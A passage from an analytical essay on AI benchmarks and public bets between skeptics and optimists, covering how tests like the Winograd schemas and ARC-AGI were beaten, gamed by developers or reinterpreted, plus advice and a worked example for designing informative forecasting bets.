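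| Levy, 1968 | No program would beat him within ten years | The rules of chess | 10 years | Won | Yes, before he lost in 1989 |
| Tromp, 1997 | No program would beat him before 2011 | The rules of Go | 13 years | Won | He had made no wider claim |
| Kapor, 2002 | No machine will pass the Turing test by 2029 | A committee | 24 years so far | Open | Not known |
| Winograd schemas, 2011 | A program would need common sense to pass | An answer key | About 8 years | Passed | Yes, about the test |
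| Brooks on taxis, 2018 | None that stop anywhere before 2032 | Brooks | 6 years | Disputed | Partly |
| ARC-AGI-1, 2019 | Existing methods could make little headway | Hidden answers | 5 years | Passed | On dates, not on his theory |
| Christiano, 2022 | 8% chance of Olympiad gold by 2025 | Christiano, by posted rules | Over 3 years | Lost | He had said beforehand how far he would move |
| Barnett and Besiroglu, 2022 | At most one of seven milestones by the deadline | Published results | 11 months (Barnett) | Conceded | Yes (Barnett) |
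| Vitor, 2022 | Image models can't reliably combine parts | Gwern | 3 years | Lost | Not reported |
| Atwood, 2022 | No fully autonomous cars by 2030 | Nobody named | 4 years so far | Open | Not known |
| Caplan, 2023 | AI won't get A's on five of six midterms by 2029 | Caplan, with appeals | 2 months to the first A | Open | On exams only |
| Marcus, 2024 | AI won't do eight of ten tasks by the end of 2027 | An agreed panel | 2 years so far | Open | No |
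| Litt, 2025 | No top-journal papers at a set cost by 2030 | Litt | 17 months | Conceded | Yes |
| ARC-AGI-2, 2025 | Combined rules would be hard for reasoning models | Hidden answers | 15 months at most | Passed | Suspects that practice helped |
| ARC-AGI-3, 2026 | AI would need more moves than people | A count of moves | 5 months | Passed | Yes |

### Lifespans

The Winograd schemas lasted about eight years, ARC-AGI-1 five, ARC-AGI-2 a little over one and ARC-AGI-3 less than half a year. A test's lifespan depends on how far its designers aimed beyond existing systems as well as on how fast the systems improved. Chollet published ARC-AGI-1 before GPT-3 existed, while ARC-AGI-2 and ARC-AGI-3 came out when reasoning models were already in use. The trend may therefore not continue, though if it did, the next test would be beaten within a couple of months.

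Recent tests on a list of beaten tests also look short-lived because they had to be beaten quickly to be included. One released in March 2026 can't have lasted nine months. The list leaves out tests that still stand, such as Kapor's challenge, which is unbeaten after 24 years.

When a test counts as beaten also depends on the threshold and the rules. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), a survey from March, lists a system that combined models from three companies and solved 72.9% of ARC-AGI-2. Human testers got 66% of test grids right, so by that measure AI beat the test in about a year. A single commercial model had passed 85% by June. Under the contest's rules, which require programs to run offline, passing 85% took until late 2026. Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, reports that four teams then did so on the private puzzles and that the winner scored 91.25%.

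A score of 100% would be the wrong target for ARC-AGI-2, although its designers say that people can solve all of it. *ARC-AGI-2 human baseline surpassed* explains that a puzzle with several test grids counted as solved if two people each got at least one grid right. Its author knows of nobody who has scored 100% on the semi-private set.

The tests also attracted different amounts of effort. Six systems entered the 2016 Winograd contest, while the 2025 ARC contest received 15,154 entries. Progress on a single test could also be uneven. Chollet, quoted in Willison (2024), noted that OpenAI's models took four years to go from 0% to 5% on ARC-AGI-1, just before o3 passed 75%.

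The designers' forecasts are better evidence of acceleration, because designers consider a test's difficulty when forecasting. On two occasions, Chollet expected a model to need about twice as long as it did.

### Gaming

"Gaming" suggests a trick, but people use the word for several practices, some of which the rules allowed.

The most literal way to game a test is to exploit flawed items. One Winograd schema says that Joe has sold his house and bought a new one, and that he will be moving out of "it" on Thursday. Kocijan and colleagues found 481,000 search results for moving out of "his old house" and two for "his new house", so a program could work out which house "it" meant by counting phrases. There is very good evidence that such flaws existed, but they explain little of the models' success, since scores hardly fell when researchers removed the sentences they had identified as flawed.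 Flaws mattered more in ARC-AGI-1, where brute-force search could solve nearly half the private puzzles. The chatbot Eugene Goostman exploited a gap in the rules by posing as a boy with poor English.

Some developers certainly trained their models on problems similar to those in the tests, because they described doing so. The first model to pass 90% on the Winograd schemas had trained on about 41,000 similar problems, and NVARC, which won the 2025 ARC contest, generated more than 100,000 valid puzzles. The evidence for commercial models is much weaker, mainly that Gemini used ARC's color code without being given it.

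*ARC-AGI-3* distinguishes between preparing for particular games and preparing for games of that type. Its designers released a program that gets 100% on the public games by replaying human moves, to show how little such a score can mean. *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification* (2026) reports nearly perfect scores on the 25 public games. Its authors hid the games' names from the models, but they warn that a model might still have recognized a game from how it looked or behaved. The 2026 contest used hidden games, which rules out memorized solutions but not preparation for that type of game. Faisal reports a winning score of 72.56%.

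The effect of a tailored harness is the easiest to measure, because a tester can run the same model with and without it. Poetiq's harness greatly improved Gemini 3 Pro's score on ARC-AGI-2, and the company reported a similar gain for Claude Opus 4.5. The Duke harness for ARC-AGI-3 helped a great deal on one game and not at all on another. Astra's adapter differs from these harnesses because nobody had built it for the games.

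The remaining practice is using extra computing, which helped o3 on ARC-AGI-1. Running Poetiq's harness cost 38 times as much per puzzle as running Gemini alone. Much of this spending may be unnecessary. Chollet and colleagues describe a puzzle that Gemini 3 Pro solved with 96 tokens of reasoning, while its Deep Think version used 138,000. Extra computing can't explain Astra's jump, though, because ARC Prize's maximum-effort run with the Standard harness cost $26,098, while the one with the adapter cost $17,332 and scored far higher. Heavy spending makes a score misleading mainly when the score is reported without the cost.

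The wagers show less gaming than the published tests, probably because no company had much to gain from winning them. When Caplan suspected that GPT-4 had seen his exam, he could give it a different one.

### Do benchmarks measure what they claim to?

A test can mislead even if nobody games it. Construct validity is how well a test's scores support claims about the ability it is meant to measure. For *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), 29 experts reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences. About 78% of the benchmarks defined what they were measuring, but nearly half of those definitions were contested. Only 53% gave any evidence of validity, and 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests when comparing results. The experts' judgments were rough. When two of them reviewed the same paper, their agreement averaged 0.52 on a scale where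 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

People often overlook these weaknesses. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) observes that AI researchers mostly report a benchmark score as if it were the ability the benchmark is meant to measure.

The skeptics' tests look better than average by these standards. The Winograd and ARC designers compared models with people from the start, while only a third of the benchmarks that Bean and colleagues reviewed did so. Chollet also began with an unusually precise definition of intelligence, although ARC scores leave out prior practice, which his definition takes into account.

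### Citing old failures

In *The Dangers of Underclaiming*, Bowman (2021) argues that researchers who want to avoid hype often go too far and make AI look worse than it is. One of his examples is a 2017 experiment by Jia and Liang, who altered the passages in a reading test in ways that fooled models but not people. The best model's score fell from 81 to 39. By 2019 a newer model scored 69 on the altered passages, making about half as many errors, yet later papers still cited the 2017 result as a fact about current systems.

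Published analyses of language models often lagged behind the newest models. Bowman looked at ten language-model analysis papers from a 2021 conference, and none covered a model released after summer 2019. The sample is small, but a few years can matter a lot. In his example, BERT did slightly worse than chance on one version of the Winograd schemas, while its successor DeBERTa scored 96%.

Bowman argues that an old model's successes probably carry over to newer models but its failures may not, because developers try to preserve the successes and fix the failures. He therefore asks anyone who reports a failure to say which model failed, whether it is much weaker than the best available, and whether someone designed the test to trick it. He also considers hype harmful.

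His last question matters for challenge problems because critics usually choose tasks that current AI does badly. If a designer keeps only the questions that one model gets wrong, that model will score zero however capable it is. A low score at launch then partly reflects how the designer chose the questions, and later models should improve somewhat. This applies less to ARC-AGI-3. Its designers wanted games that were hard for AI, but the screening they describe used human players and random moves rather than the failures of a particular model.

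Results now go out of date much faster than in Bowman's examples. In March 2026 the best models scored below 1% on ARC-AGI-3, but anyone who still said so in September was badly wrong.

### Revised claims

It is unfair to accuse critics of moving the goalposts when they issue a harder test that they announced beforehand. *ARC-AGI-3* described the gap between AI and people as "definitionally a moving target" that would require new versions, and ARC Prize's testing policy plans roughly one a year. Chollet and colleagues previewed the ARC-AGI-3 games in January 2026, while ARC-AGI-2 was still unbeaten. The drawback of this policy is that no single result can end the dispute.

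Changing the test conditions is more suspect because it can directly alter the result. But the best-known change, the new harness for Astra, helped the AI. The scoring change in April also helped the AI, and the foundation made it before any model had done well.

Even a well-meant rule change can cause trouble for bettors. The creator of *When will the first model reach 50*, a prediction market on ARC-AGI-3, had to adopt the new scoring halfway through because scores under the old rules weren't available, so traders' existing bets were now subject to different terms. Scott Alexander's amendment to the image bet was worse, because he unilaterally replaced people with robots and then declared that he had won.

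ARC Prize has also reversed a claim about its games. In the paper, it called the public set "materially easier" than the private one, but it now says in its policy that the public set is harder than the semi-private one. The foundation looks for leaks by comparing scores on the public and semi-private sets, so it needs to know what difference to expect.

Revisions are hardest to judge when they keep a test's written terms but change what passing means. The Winograd designers decided that the schemas hadn't required common sense after all. Chollet described o3's reasoning as a search for programs, which made o3's success fit his theory. Brooks counted language models as the "next big thing" beyond deep learning, although they are a form of it.

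Some claims can't be settled by any such test. Bowman accepts Bender and Koller's argument that a model trained only on text can't learn meaning, if meaning is defined as how language relates to the world outside it. But he points out that the argument implies nothing about how well a model will do tasks that involve only text. Results on those tasks therefore can't support or refute it.

Believers revise their claims too. McCarthy bet that a program would beat Levy, and after losing said he had wanted an intelligent program. The University of Reading's contest treated Turing's forecast as a pass mark. Musk moved his date for AI smarter than any human from 2025 to 2026. Skeptics seem more likely to reinterpret a result, and believers to change the date. Date changes are easier to notice than reinterpretations, but they can continue for just as long.

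### Learning or evasion

One way to tell whether a critic is learning or evading is to check whether they said what a pass would not show before they saw the result. The ARC-AGI-3 designers did so at launch, and Chollet had done so for ARC-AGI-1 in his interview with Patel. But he hadn't said that he would count a long chain of reasoning as program search, so he deserves less credit for that part of his explanation. Brooks had not ruled out remote advice in advance, and McCarthy had not ruled out brute force.

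If a test's designer says beforehand that systems without the ability would pass half the time, the designer has admitted that the test is weak, because a pass can then at most double the odds that a system has the ability. Someone who says this only after a machine passes may be choosing the number to avoid changing their mind.

Saying that a test won't prove general intelligence is not enough, because that is true of almost any test. A critic should also say what a pass would show, since a critic who can't name anything risks nothing by setting the test. Chollet came close to doing this when he told Patel what a score of 80% within a year might mean for general intelligence.

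A revision made after the result may still be correct, since engineers do find shortcuts that nobody foresaw. But the critic should count the original prediction as wrong as well as announce a better theory. Kocijan and colleagues did this for the Winograd schemas and named five people whose warnings had turned out to be right.

### What the record leaves out

The table probably makes skeptics look worse than they are. A bet that AI will do something by a certain date can end early only in the believer's favor, because the skeptic has to wait for the deadline. Suppose people made ten bets in 2022 that run until 2030, and each side will eventually win five. By 2026 the believers might have won three and the skeptics none. Likewise, believers have won every bet in the table that was made in 2022 or later and has ended, while the bets by Atwood, Caplan and Marcus aren't due yet.

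Publicity adds to this effect. The press reports when a machine passes a famous test but not when a predicted advance misses its deadline, and Brooks had to collect the car industry's failed predictions himself. There is also some bias in the other direction, because a critic who named an obscure task had little reason to remind anyone of it if a model solved it the next month.

Reporting only the best result can also mislead. Kocijan and colleagues quote a complaint by Trichelair and others that if ten programs guessed at random on the schemas, the best would have more than a one-in-three chance of scoring above 55%. The same reasoning casts doubt on the 2016 contest, where the best of six systems scored 58% on 60 problems. If all six had chosen at random between two answers, the best would have scored at least that high about 54% of the time.

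Musk never took up Marcus's bets, so they produced no result. The bets that were settled are those where two people could agree on terms, and they tend to concern exams, games and proofs, where the winner is fairly clear. Chollet and colleagues argue that AI reasoning systems do best where a model has enough background knowledge and can get reliable feedback on its answers. Questions that are easy to bet on are therefore often the easiest for developers to train a model on, so a record of settled bets will tend to overstate how well AI does at other tasks.

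## How to design a test or bet that informs forecasts

A test or bet is most useful to forecasters if the two sides expect different results and would find it hard to explain the result away. Six rules help with this, and each has a drawback.

Designers should write down in advance what they would conclude from a pass or a failure, preferably as probabilities. The Winograd designers never did this, so after models passed they had to work out how much common sense the schemas had required. The drawback is that nobody foresees every shortcut, so a designer who commits to a figure will sometimes have to admit that it was wrong.

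A test or bet should also fix the harness, the computing budget and how much the system may be tailored to the task. In *Tool Use Reduces Depth-Induced Collapse in OOD Reasoning* (2026), leading models solved 1% of the problems with the most steps without tools, and 88% when they could write and run code. A test should allow tools if it is meant to forecast what AI will do at work, but not if it is meant to show what a model can work out unaided. Fixed conditions go out of date, though. Nobody signing a bet in 2022 could have specified how a model should summarize its record of a long game. A long-term bet can instead fix a principle, such as allowing any settings that a company offers to all its customers.

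The private test set should contain different kinds of puzzles from the public examples, because developers can train on thousands of puzzles that resemble the public ones. But a system might then score lower on the private set either because it was trained for the public puzzles or because the private ones are harder. Distinguishing these explanations requires testing people on both sets.

A bet needs a named judge, a substitute judge and a procedure for settling disputes. One trader on the market *Will we reach "weak AGI" by the end of 2025?* wanted to bet on this kind of question but refused because the outcome would be decided by "industry experts", whom the trader considered biased. But a good judge may be hard to find, and detailed terms put off some opponents.

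Both sides should record probabilities. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reviews forecasts made in 2022 by AI experts and by superforecasters, people with unusually good forecasting records. The experts had given probabilities of 21.4%, 25% and 43.5% to the scores that language models later reached on three benchmarks, and the superforecasters had given 9.3%, 7.2% and 20.1%. Because these probabilities were recorded, we can see that both groups underestimated progress and that the superforecasters did so by more. The three results are not independent, however, because the same advances in language models raised all three scores. Multiplying the three ratios of expert to superforecaster probabilities, which gives 17 to 1, would therefore overstate the evidence in the experts' favor.

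Several milestones of increasing difficulty are better than one, because a single threshold shows only whether AI has reached it. But each side can later cite the milestone that suits it, so the terms should specify which one determines the payout.

### Scrambling the names

A designer can also build in checks that help explain a result. *PlanBench* (2022), from Subbarao Kambhampati's group at Arizona State University, includes 600 problems in which a model must plan how to rearrange three to five blocks. The group also gives models the same problems with misleading names. In *On the Planning Abilities of Large Language Models* (2023), "pickup" becomes "attack", "unstack" becomes "feast" and an empty hand becomes "harmony". The rules don't change, so every solution to one version also solves the other with the names translated. If a model does worse on the renamed version, the puzzle's difficulty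 can't be the reason.

The first two rows of scores below come from *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?* (Valmeekam, Stechly and Kambhampati, 2024). The others come from *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp, 2025), which used 360 much harder problems of eight kinds, some with hundreds of blocks.

| System | Problems | Ordinary names | Scrambled names |
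|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | PlanBench | 35% | 0.2% |
| o1-preview | PlanBench | 97.8% | 52.8% |
| GPT-4.1 | Harder set | 6% | 0% |
| GPT-5 | Harder set | 57% | 42% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Harder set | 68% | 64% |
| Best classical planning program | Harder set | 65% | 65% |

Kambhampati's group concluded that GPT-4's successes were probably due to pattern matching, since a model that was really reasoning should still have solved the problems after the names were changed. That was a fair conclusion about GPT-4, which solved only one scrambled problem in 600, and only 10% even when the researchers gave it the translation.

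The argument is much weaker for Gemini 3.1 Pro, whose total fell only from 245 solved problems to 231 with the new names. It sometimes recognized a puzzle from its structure, so it may have remembered similar ones. But Corrêa and colleagues found this in only four of the eight kinds of problem, and its total fell by seven both on those four (from 104 to 97) and on the other four (from 141 to 134). Recognition therefore doesn't seem to explain why the new names made so little difference.

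A model that scores lower with scrambled names relies on familiar words, but it may still be able to plan, since familiar words probably help people too. Once published, scrambled names can also end up in training data. When Valmeekam and colleagues used fresh random strings, o1-preview's score fell from 52.8% to 37.3%, though they also changed the prompt format.

Some language models still depend heavily on the names used in a problem. Debnath, Adedigba and Mallipeddi (2026), in *When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs*, renamed a growing share of the terms in block-stacking problems. The share of valid plans fell from 67.5% with no terms renamed to 40% with all of them renamed.

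### Raising the size

Another check is to keep a puzzle's rules fixed while making it larger. *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple, 2025) did this with four puzzles. One was the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, never putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With *n* disks this takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves, or 31 for five disks and 255 for eight.

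Reasoning models such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1 solved small versions of the puzzles, but beyond a certain size their accuracy fell to nearly zero. They also wrote less reasoning as the puzzles approached that size, although they hadn't reached their output limit. Giving them the solution procedure didn't help. The researchers took this as evidence of a fundamental limit in how such models reason.

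Lawsen (2025) replied within days in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, a comment written mostly by the AI model Claude Opus. Lawsen's most damaging point concerned a puzzle in which actors and their agents cross a river, and no actor may be with someone else's agent unless their own is there. Apple had included versions with six or more pairs and a boat for three, which have no solution, and marked the models wrong for not solving them. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025) gives the limits as three pairs for a two-person boat and five pairs for a three-person boat.

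Lawsen also argued that long lists of moves ran into output limits, and that models sometimes cut their answers short to save space. When he asked for a program that prints the moves for 15 disks, several models nearly always wrote a correct one, though he ran few trials.

In a revised version, Shojaee and colleagues dropped towers of more than 12 disks and crossings with six or more pairs. They noted that models had already failed with three pairs, which takes only 11 moves. The models had begun to fail on the tower at seven or eight disks. The solution for eight disks takes about 2,550 tokens at Lawsen's estimate of 10 tokens per move, and the models could use 64,000. The models' first mistake usually came around the 40th move. The researchers had not accepted programs as answers because the standard solutions were probably in the training data, so writing one would show little about reasoning.

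Apple's researchers have the stronger argument about output limits, because a model that stops early to save space leaves an unfinished list rather than an illegal move. But their data don't establish a fundamental limit. A model that gets each move right 99% of the time will complete 31 moves without error 73% of the time, 255 moves 8% of the time and 1,023 moves almost never. Its accuracy collapses as the puzzle grows, although its skill at each move stays the same. *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (2026), which extends the design to nine puzzles and newer models, also attributes the collapse on the Tower of Hanoi to small errors that compound.

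Length can't be the whole explanation, because Claude nearly always managed the 31 moves for five disks but not the 11 moves for three pairs. The researchers suspect that larger river-crossing puzzles are rarer on the web. A designer could test that idea by scrambling the names in both puzzles. In any such test, a program should first confirm that every puzzle has a solution, and the results should include the position of the first mistake as well as the final score.

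### Asking more than once

Humanity's First Exam, the collection of easy questions from Kelly and colleagues, adds a check for consistency. A model gets credit for a question only if it answers all four versions correctly on all four tries. This requirement lowered the five best models' scores from about 97% to 86%. It also separates models that look almost equal on an ordinary test. Claude Opus 5.5 was 6.6 percentage points behind GPT-6.2 Astra on single tries and 29.4 points behind on the stricter measure. Across all 18 models, about half of the shortfall came from questions a model always missed and half from questions it missed only sometimes.

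The researchers chose questions that models from the spring had got wrong. This makes those models look worse than they are, but the top scorers in November were all other models. The researchers also kept 432 of the 544 questions private.

Repeated testing costs more, and its results are hard to compare with human performance. The people in the study answered only one version of each question, and only once. If their mistakes were independent, they would get all 16 answers right only 21% of the time at their 90.8% accuracy. Their mistakes are surely not independent, but nobody has measured how consistently people answer, so the 86% doesn't show that models are less reliable than people.

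### Reusing skeptics' tests in forecasts

Forecasters often borrow skeptics' tests because somebody has already defined a pass. A long-running Metaculus question asks when the first "weakly general AI" will appear. It requires a single system to do four things:

- reliably pass a Turing test of the kind that would have won the Loebner Prize's silver medal
- score at least 90% on a robust version of the Winograd schemas, such as WinoGrande
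- reach the 75th percentile on the math section of the SAT, working from images of the pages
- learn the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* well enough to explore all 24 rooms, with less than 100 hours of play

*On the Loebner Silver Prize (a Turing test)* (2023) argued that the Turing test was the hardest part because it is the only part in which someone tries to make the AI fail. In February 2026, however, Blockchain.News' *Metacalculus Bet Update* reported a tally by Ethan Mollick, a business professor who writes about AI, in which the Atari game was the only part AI had not yet passed. He credited GPT-4.5 with passing the Turing test, GPT-3 with the schemas and GPT-4 with the SAT.

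This tally is too generous, because the question requires one system and Mollick's list has three. GPT-3 had also scored below the required 90% on the schemas. A current model could probably do all three, but somebody still has to run the Atari trial. A model that can learn the ARC-AGI-3 games might well learn this one too, but developers have little to gain from showing that on a game from 1984. The date of "weakly general AI" may therefore depend on whether anyone runs the trial. Separate forecasts for the four parts would have been more informative, because they would have shown how much earlier AI passed the language tasks.

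A question also becomes hard to resolve if one of its components disappears. The Loebner contest last took place in 2019. Metaculus' *When will the Loebner Prize award a silver medal* (2021) closed in March 2025 with the result "Ambiguous", so its forecasters, whose median date was 2031, never learned whether they were right. The "weakly general AI" question remained usable because it required only a test of the same type, but Metaculus then had to infer from old transcripts how hard that test should be. Forecasters can reduce this problem by naming a substitute test at the start, though it will rarely be exactly as hard.

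### Designing the test with an opponent

In *AI assists adversarial collaboration in debate on minority salience*, Mellers, Yuan and colleagues define adversarial collaboration as opposing scientists jointly designing decisive tests. The opponents look for an experiment on which their predictions differ and agree beforehand how to interpret the results. This makes it harder for the losing side to complain about the test.

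Joint design can also produce a test that matters little to either side. *The role of active inference in conscious awareness* describes this problem in a collaboration between proponents of rival theories of consciousness. The researchers needed a prediction from every theory for each experiment, so they sometimes had to settle for predictions peripheral to the theories. In the survey by Isch and colleagues, about 34% of scholars who had tried the method reported that someone's beliefs had changed, 24% reported no change and 41% said it was complicated.

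The Forecasting Research Institute made a large attempt at this in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues matched 11 people who were worried about an AI-caused catastrophe by 2100 with 11 skeptics. Nine of the skeptics were superforecasters, and all of the worried participants were experts in relevant fields. The two groups argued in writing and on video calls. The median skeptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median worried participant spent 31.

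The worried group's median estimate fell only from 25% to 20%, and the skeptics' rose only from 0.10% to 0.12%. Some of even this small change didn't come from the groups persuading each other. Three of the six worried participants who lowered their estimates said they did so because policymakers and the public had begun paying more attention to AI risk after GPT-4 came out.

Each group could summarize the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding doesn't seem to have caused their disagreement. They also expected similar progress in AI. The median skeptic gave a 90% chance that AI would exceed human cognitive performance in more than 95% of economically relevant domains by 2100, and the median worried participant gave 88%. They disagreed about what would follow and how soon, so a test of whether AI becomes that capable could do little to bring them together.

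The Forecasting Research Institute measured how useful a question would be before anyone knew the answer. A question's value of information is how much the answer should change one person's belief on average, and its value of discrimination is how much it should change the gap between two people's beliefs. Suppose someone puts the risk of catastrophe at 25% and thinks an event has a 20% chance of happening by 2030. If the event would lower their estimate to 6.2% and its absence would raise it to 29.7%, asking whether it will happen is worthwhile. The institute also gives the example of Eve, who puts the risk at 3% whether or not a major cyberattack happens first. The cyberattack question has no value of information for her on this risk, though the answer may be important for other reasons.

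### A model bet

The ARC tests left open whether leading models can plan in really unfamiliar settings or only in settings like those they have practiced on. Suppose an optimist is 80% sure that the best public models will be able to do this by October 2027, and a skeptic is 30% sure. They could agree on these terms:

- On October 1, 2027, the optimist names one AI model that anyone can use.
- A designer whom both sides accept then writes three sets of 20 puzzles, each of which takes 30 to 50 moves. The first set has familiar kinds of puzzles. The second has new kinds and states their rules. The third has new kinds whose rules the model must discover by trying moves.
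- Every name is a random string. A program confirms that each puzzle has a solution, and at least three out of four adults must be able to solve a shorter version.
- The model runs with settings that its developer offers to all customers. It has no web access and can't run code, and each try may cost up to $20.
- The model solves a puzzle by succeeding on all four tries, with new names each time. It passes a set by solving at least 16 puzzles, and the test stops at the first set it fails.
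- The model first attempts the familiar puzzles under ordinary names. If it solves fewer than 16, the puzzles are too hard and the bet is off.
- A named planning researcher settles disputes within 30 days and can replace a faulty puzzle. A named substitute takes over if necessary.
- The optimist wins $1,000 if the model passes all three sets, and otherwise pays the skeptic $600.

A test of twenty puzzles with a pass mark of 16 is enough to separate a good model from a mediocre one. A model that solves 90% of such puzzles will pass about 96% of the time, and one that solves 60% will pass about 5% of the time.

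Before signing, the two sides agree on how likely each result would be if the optimist's claim were true and if it were false. Once the result is known, each side can use Bayes' rule to update its probability that the claim is true.

| Sets passed | Chance if the claim is true | Chance if it is false | Optimist's new estimate | Skeptic's new estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2% | 15% | 35% | 5% |
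| First only | 8% | 45% | 42% | 7% |
| First two | 30% | 30% | 80% | 30% |
| All three | 60% | 10% | 96% | 72% |

The stakes follow from the last row. The optimist should give the model a 50% chance of passing all three sets (0.8 × 60% + 0.2 × 10%). By the same calculation, the skeptic should give it 25%. If the optimist puts up $600 and the skeptic $1,000, the bet breaks even at a 37.5% chance of passing, halfway between their estimates, so each side expects to gain $200 on average.

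If the model passes exactly two sets, the skeptic collects $600, but neither side has reason to change their mind. A model that can plan in unfamiliar settings might still be bad at discovering rules, and one that relies on practice might have seen enough similar puzzles to pass the second set. The bettors should therefore publish the whole table, not just who won.

The gap between their estimates starts at 50 percentage points. Averaging over the possible results, the optimist expects it to shrink to about 34 points and the skeptic expects 36. Either way, the expected reduction is roughly 30% of the disagreement, compared with 5% for one of the best questions in the study of AI risk. The reduction is larger here because the bet covers a single ability and because we assume the two sides agree on the middle columns. Real bettors should negotiate those columns before they negotiate the stakes.

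The full test could cost $6,400 in computing alone, four times the combined stakes, so the bettors would probably need a sponsor.
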